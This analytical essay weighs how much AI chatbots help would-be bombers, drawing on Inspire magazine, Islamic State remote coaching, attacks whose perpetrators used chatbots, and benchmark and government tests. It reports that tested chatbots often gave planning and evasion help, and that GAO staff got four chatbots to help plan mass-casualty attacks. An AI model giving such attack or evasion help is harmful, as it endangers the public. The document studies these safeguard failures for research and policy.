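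For this reason, Reed and Ingram argue that the magazine's worldview matters more than its instructions. In that worldview, Sunni Muslims face a crisis, outsiders have caused it, and only the group can solve it. Extreme violence seems more reasonable as the crisis appears worse.

Copeland's history gives them some support. SPLC's *Once Again, The Turner Diaries Inspires Bloodshed* reports that he told police the white supremacist novel The Turner Diaries had inspired him. The manuals only became dangerous once he had a reason to use them. But he got his reason and his method from separate places, and so did the plotters Holbrook studied. They chose their ideological material with some care, much of it on copied CDs that seem to have come from associates, and downloaded their manuals in bulk. The San Bernardino attackers apparently used guides from Inspire but pledged allegiance to Islamic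 State, al-Qaeda's rival. People who already want to attack can evidently use instructions from wherever they find them, including a magazine published by a group they don't follow.

Reed and Ingram are probably right about why so few readers try, but their argument does much less to explain what happens to those who do. Holbrook's two men had a target, a hatred of Jews that seems to have been long-standing, and more propaganda than they needed, but they still failed at the chemistry.

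## What do these cases imply about how much AI adds?

The two men in Holbrook's study had an enormous collection of instructions but apparently nobody to ask about them. They could have asked a chatbot questions at any hour, without contacting another extremist. The disagreement among people who cite Inspire in arguments about AI is mostly about how much difference that would make.

### The "already on the internet" argument

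On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, said the chatbot had given him "information already publicly available on the internet" along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

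There is a good argument for this, even though it sounds like an excuse. Books and websites have offered instructions for simple bombs for decades, and chatbots learned from much the same text. Nobody has shown that earlier jumps in access, including the web itself, caused a wave of successful bombings. If those jumps had so little effect, the smaller one from chatbots should have even less.

Some terrorism researchers took the argument further in May 2026. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) summarises their case that AI makes terrorism more efficient rather than transforming it, and that many of the feared threats are still hypothetical. Terrorists have also tended to favour cheap, simple technology, and someone who can't build a bomb can attack with a knife or a car without a chatbot's help. Broekaret and Clarke similarly conclude that AI only moderately worsens the more likely scenarios,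 such as help with planning, though they add that small gains in efficiency can compound.

The usual reply is that having instructions doesn't mean being able to use them. Holbrook's pair had plenty of instructions and still failed, and readers can't ask a magazine follow-up questions. Hadley, who runs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, contrasts finding The Anarchist Cookbook online with having an AI model recreate it, add to it and coach the reader. He thinks small corrections and encouragement add up over a long conversation, while sceptics imagine a single disclosure that makes someone able to build a device.

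This reply is right about the text but proves less than its supporters want. The failures show room for better help, but a novice may also lack steady hands, money or resolve, which a chatbot can't supply.

*Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion piece in Breaking Defense, compares the Boston bombing with the far deadlier Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and attributes the difference to the Oklahoma bombers' "superior access to information". But the Boston brothers seem to have had better access, since they had the internet, while the Oklahoma bombers relied on manuals, a novel and their military training. If anything, the comparison suggests that training and preparation matter more than access to information.

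### Skill and detection

A plotter has to build a working device and avoid arrest. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers both. AI could make plotters more skilled by giving them better help than they could get elsewhere. It could also make them harder to detect, either by giving them good advice on avoiding capture or by removing their need to contact other people for support.

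The many informants in the unsuccessful plots that Gruenewald and colleagues studied suggest that plotters' need to contact other people has helped the police a great deal. A plotter who takes his questions to a chatbot doesn't risk asking an undercover officer.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose 100 people plot bombings, 20% go undetected, and 25% of those build a working device. That gives 5 attacks. The other rows show what happens if AI changes one or both percentages.

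| Invented scenario | Go undetected | Of those, build a working device | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 25% | 5 |
| AI raises skill only | 20% | 40% | 8 |
| AI lowers detection only | 30% | 25% | 7.5 |
| AI does both | 30% | 40% | 12 |

Greater skill alone adds 3 attacks and lower detection alone adds 2.5, but together they add 7, because the extra plotters who escape the police are also better at building bombs. Small changes in detection matter a lot when the police stop most plots. If they catch 70% of plotters instead of 80%, the number of attacks rises by half with no change in skill.

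AI could also make plotters easier to catch, since a chatbot company may keep a record of the conversation. If using AI cut the undetected share to 12.5% while still raising the building rate to 40%, there would be 5 attacks, as many as without AI. For now, companies and police make poor use of these records. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that a platform's safety systems had detected concerning activity in the case of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. But there was no established channel for passing such warnings to the police.

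The example also holds the number of plotters at 100, but AI might change that number. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that AI combines the adaptability of a human guide with the secrecy of working alone. They therefore expect more people to attempt attacks and more of the attempts to succeed. They are less confident that the attacks would be more severe, because the physical barriers remain. They predict the direction of each change but not its size, so we can't use their predictions to judge whether the real effect is closer to 5.1 attacks or 12.

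### Remote coaching by Islamic State

The closest precedent for interactive help is remote coaching, in which an experienced person guides an attacker live through online messages. From about 2014, Islamic State operatives, usually based in Raqqa, Syria, coached sympathisers abroad this way.

The most ambitious known case is a 2017 plot to bomb an airliner flying from Sydney to Abu Dhabi with 400 passengers. *Operation Silves* reconstructs it from trial evidence. Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, two brothers in Sydney, were put in touch with a coach by a third brother, who was fighting for Islamic State in Raqqa. Danish journalists identified the coach as Basil Hassan, a trained engineer. Khaled repeatedly sent photos of his work to Syria for feedback, and the coach replied with voice messages, videos and corrections. Chatbots that accept images can now do much the same, and GovAI compares online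 mentors to AI that troubleshoots and tailors its advice.

The coaching partly worked. On 15 July 2017 the brothers took a functioning bomb to Sydney airport, hidden in the luggage of a fourth brother who knew nothing about it. But Islamic State had mailed most of that bomb to Australia, partly built. When Khaled tried to make explosives himself from a video Hassan had sent, he decided it was too difficult and dangerous. He also tried to make a chemical weapon, sending photographs as he went, but forensic tests later showed that he had got the chemistry wrong.

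The airliner plot failed at the check-in desk, where an airline employee objected to the amount of hand luggage. Khaled took the bomb out of the bag and later lied to Hassan about what had happened. A remote coach knows only what the plotter tells him, and an AI coach would have the same problem. An AI model also can't yet mail anyone a nearly finished bomb.

Most remotely coached plotters failed, as sceptics of remote coaching point out and *Operation Silves* also acknowledges. In seven American plots from 2015 and 2016 with some link to an online coach, the only people who died were some of the attackers. Coaches had to work with whoever answered them, and many of their recruits were careless, mentally ill or incompetent. Elsewhere, most of the deaths that followed coaching came from simple attacks, such as a shooting in Jakarta that killed four people and the murder of a priest in Normandy.

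But the failures are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. In five of the seven American plots, the plotter was also in touch with an FBI informant or undercover agent. Coaches and recruits had to find each other online, in places where the FBI was also looking. Someone who uses a chatbot doesn't have to search for a coach. Good coaches were also scarce, and airstrikes killed several of them, while a chatbot can help many people at once.

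But human coaches had their own advantages. They wanted the attack to happen, sometimes had practical experience, and could arrange money and weapons. The coaching record suggests that interactive help makes some difference to a competent plotter and very little to a hopeless one. A teenager in Melbourne built pipe bombs under a coach's instructions in 2015, before the police arrested him. The Khayats couldn't make an explosive, even though they had years of experience in manual work and Khaled had fought in the Lebanese army.

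### How chatbots answer

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, has produced the most direct measurement of what chatbots will tell a would-be attacker. It announced the benchmark on 1 July in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). The testers asked 27 leading models single questions, with no follow-up, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. To measure uplift, they had software run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, and graded the difference between those findings and the models' responses.

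About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The news report *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) misreported this as about a third of chatbots. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. They refused about 80% of those about explosives, which suggests that developers had trained them hard to refuse requests about the most obvious danger.

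The models complied much more often with other kinds of requests. Hadley reports that they complied with roughly two-thirds of requests in a group that covered planning, autonomous operations and operational security, meaning how to avoid discovery. If GovAI is right that detection matters as much as skill, developers have put their strongest safeguards on skill and weaker ones on an equally important factor.

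The result challenges the "already on the internet" argument because the testers compared the answers with web search. But they graded only the text, and nobody tried to build anything. An answer that an expert grader finds more useful than a search may still leave a novice stuck at the same point. The sample also included two models with their safeguards removed, which complied with nearly everything. If every model received the same number of questions, those two could account for up to about a fifth of the usable answers.

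In other ways the benchmark probably understates the help available. It covered only 26 of about 150 types of misuse, and it used single questions, which left out the long conversations that make a chatbot more like a coach than a manual.

A later US government test had the same limitation. Staff at the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, posed as members of the public and got four leading chatbots (Grok, Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT) to help them plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid (Meyer, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, November 2026). The test is good evidence that safeguards on the most widely used chatbots can fail, but it doesn't show whether the plans would have worked.

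### Attacks in which the attackers used AI

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of publicly known plots and attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. By July 2026 it had over 30 entries, which the organisation links to more than 70 deaths. The list shows that attackers use AI, but not that AI caused the deaths, since it would include an attacker who asked a chatbot something he could have quickly looked up.

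The Las Vegas explosion looks like a case of this kind. Livelsberger was a long-serving soldier with far more training than Inspire's intended readers, and nobody else died. ChatGPT may have saved him some searching, but no public evidence shows that he needed it.

In May 2025 Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying him with large amounts of material. Park had stayed at Bartkus's home, where the two men reportedly ran experiments in the garage. An accomplice, supplies and practice explain a working bomb more fully than a chatbot does, although the chatbot may have contributed.

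The car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025 is harder to dismiss. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the Indian charge sheet describes a member of the cell asking a commercial chatbot for help designing a device, in a plot that killed eleven people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT and the cell as aligned with al-Qaeda. However, the cell included medical professionals, who would have had some scientific training, and it produced its explosive only after repeated experiments. The chatbot could have shortened those experiments, but a record that someone asked it for help doesn't show whether it gave any useful help.

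The Tumbler Ridge attacker allegedly consulted ChatGPT too, but used guns, so the case isn't evidence about bomb-making. In Montreal, police arrested a teenager in August 2026 over a suspected plan to attack a school. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* quotes the police allegation that he had used AI in the "potential planning", but most details are still secret. If the allegation is true, the arrest shows that police can still catch a plotter who uses AI.

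The most detailed evidence concerns an insurgency, not lone plotters. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a study by Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, who held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. They told her that both main factions had used AI for weapons support, planning, security and reviewing missions. According to ADF Magazine, the groups had specialised units and internal training for using AI. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one former fighter on its appeal: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

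The Boko Haram fighters' accounts are the clearest testimony that AI helps people work out what went wrong without repeated dangerous attempts, which is where readers of manuals fail. The accounts rely on memory, and nobody has checked whether the fighters' bombs improved. Boko Haram also had weapons, territory and experienced members who could spot a bad answer. A lone beginner has none of these, so he may get much less from the same chatbot. AI could therefore help existing groups more than the isolated amateurs for whom AQAP wrote the Inspire article.

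### Why simple bombs are a poor guide to biological and chemical weapons

Both sides sometimes apply the Inspire case to biological and chemical weapons, where the baseline success rate is very different. Some amateurs can build a pressure-cooker bomb from a public manual, so AI can only raise a success rate that is already above zero. Hardly anyone without specialist training could make an effective biological weapon, however much they read. Some of the relevant knowledge is scattered through technical literature, and much of it is laboratory skill that people learn from colleagues. An AI that teaches well could therefore help more than it could with a bomb, but there are also more steps at which advice alone isn't enough.

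The possible harm also differs. Bombings have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack, but a contagious disease could spread far beyond its first victims. Raising an attacker's chance of success from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand would be trivial for a pipe bomb but could be alarming for a pandemic.

AI might also delay detection. Investigators have traditionally watched for suspicious purchases, the movements of trained people and unusual laboratory activity. GNET argues that AI moves the early learning into private conversations that investigators can't see, but does not remove the physical constraints behind these signs. A plotter would still need materials and somewhere to work.

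Researchers have run experiments in biology comparing people with and without AI. RAND (2024) asked teams to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between the plans of those with AI and those with only the internet. Models have improved a lot since then. In a 2026 study by researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written biology problems as novices without it.

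In a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, by contrast, AI gave novices no statistically significant advantage. The research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI or the internet alone on harmless tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

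The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results may already understate what AI can do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. Still, the two newer studies found that AI helped novices a great deal with written answers and much less clearly once they had to do the work by hand, a contrast much like the one in Holbrook's case.
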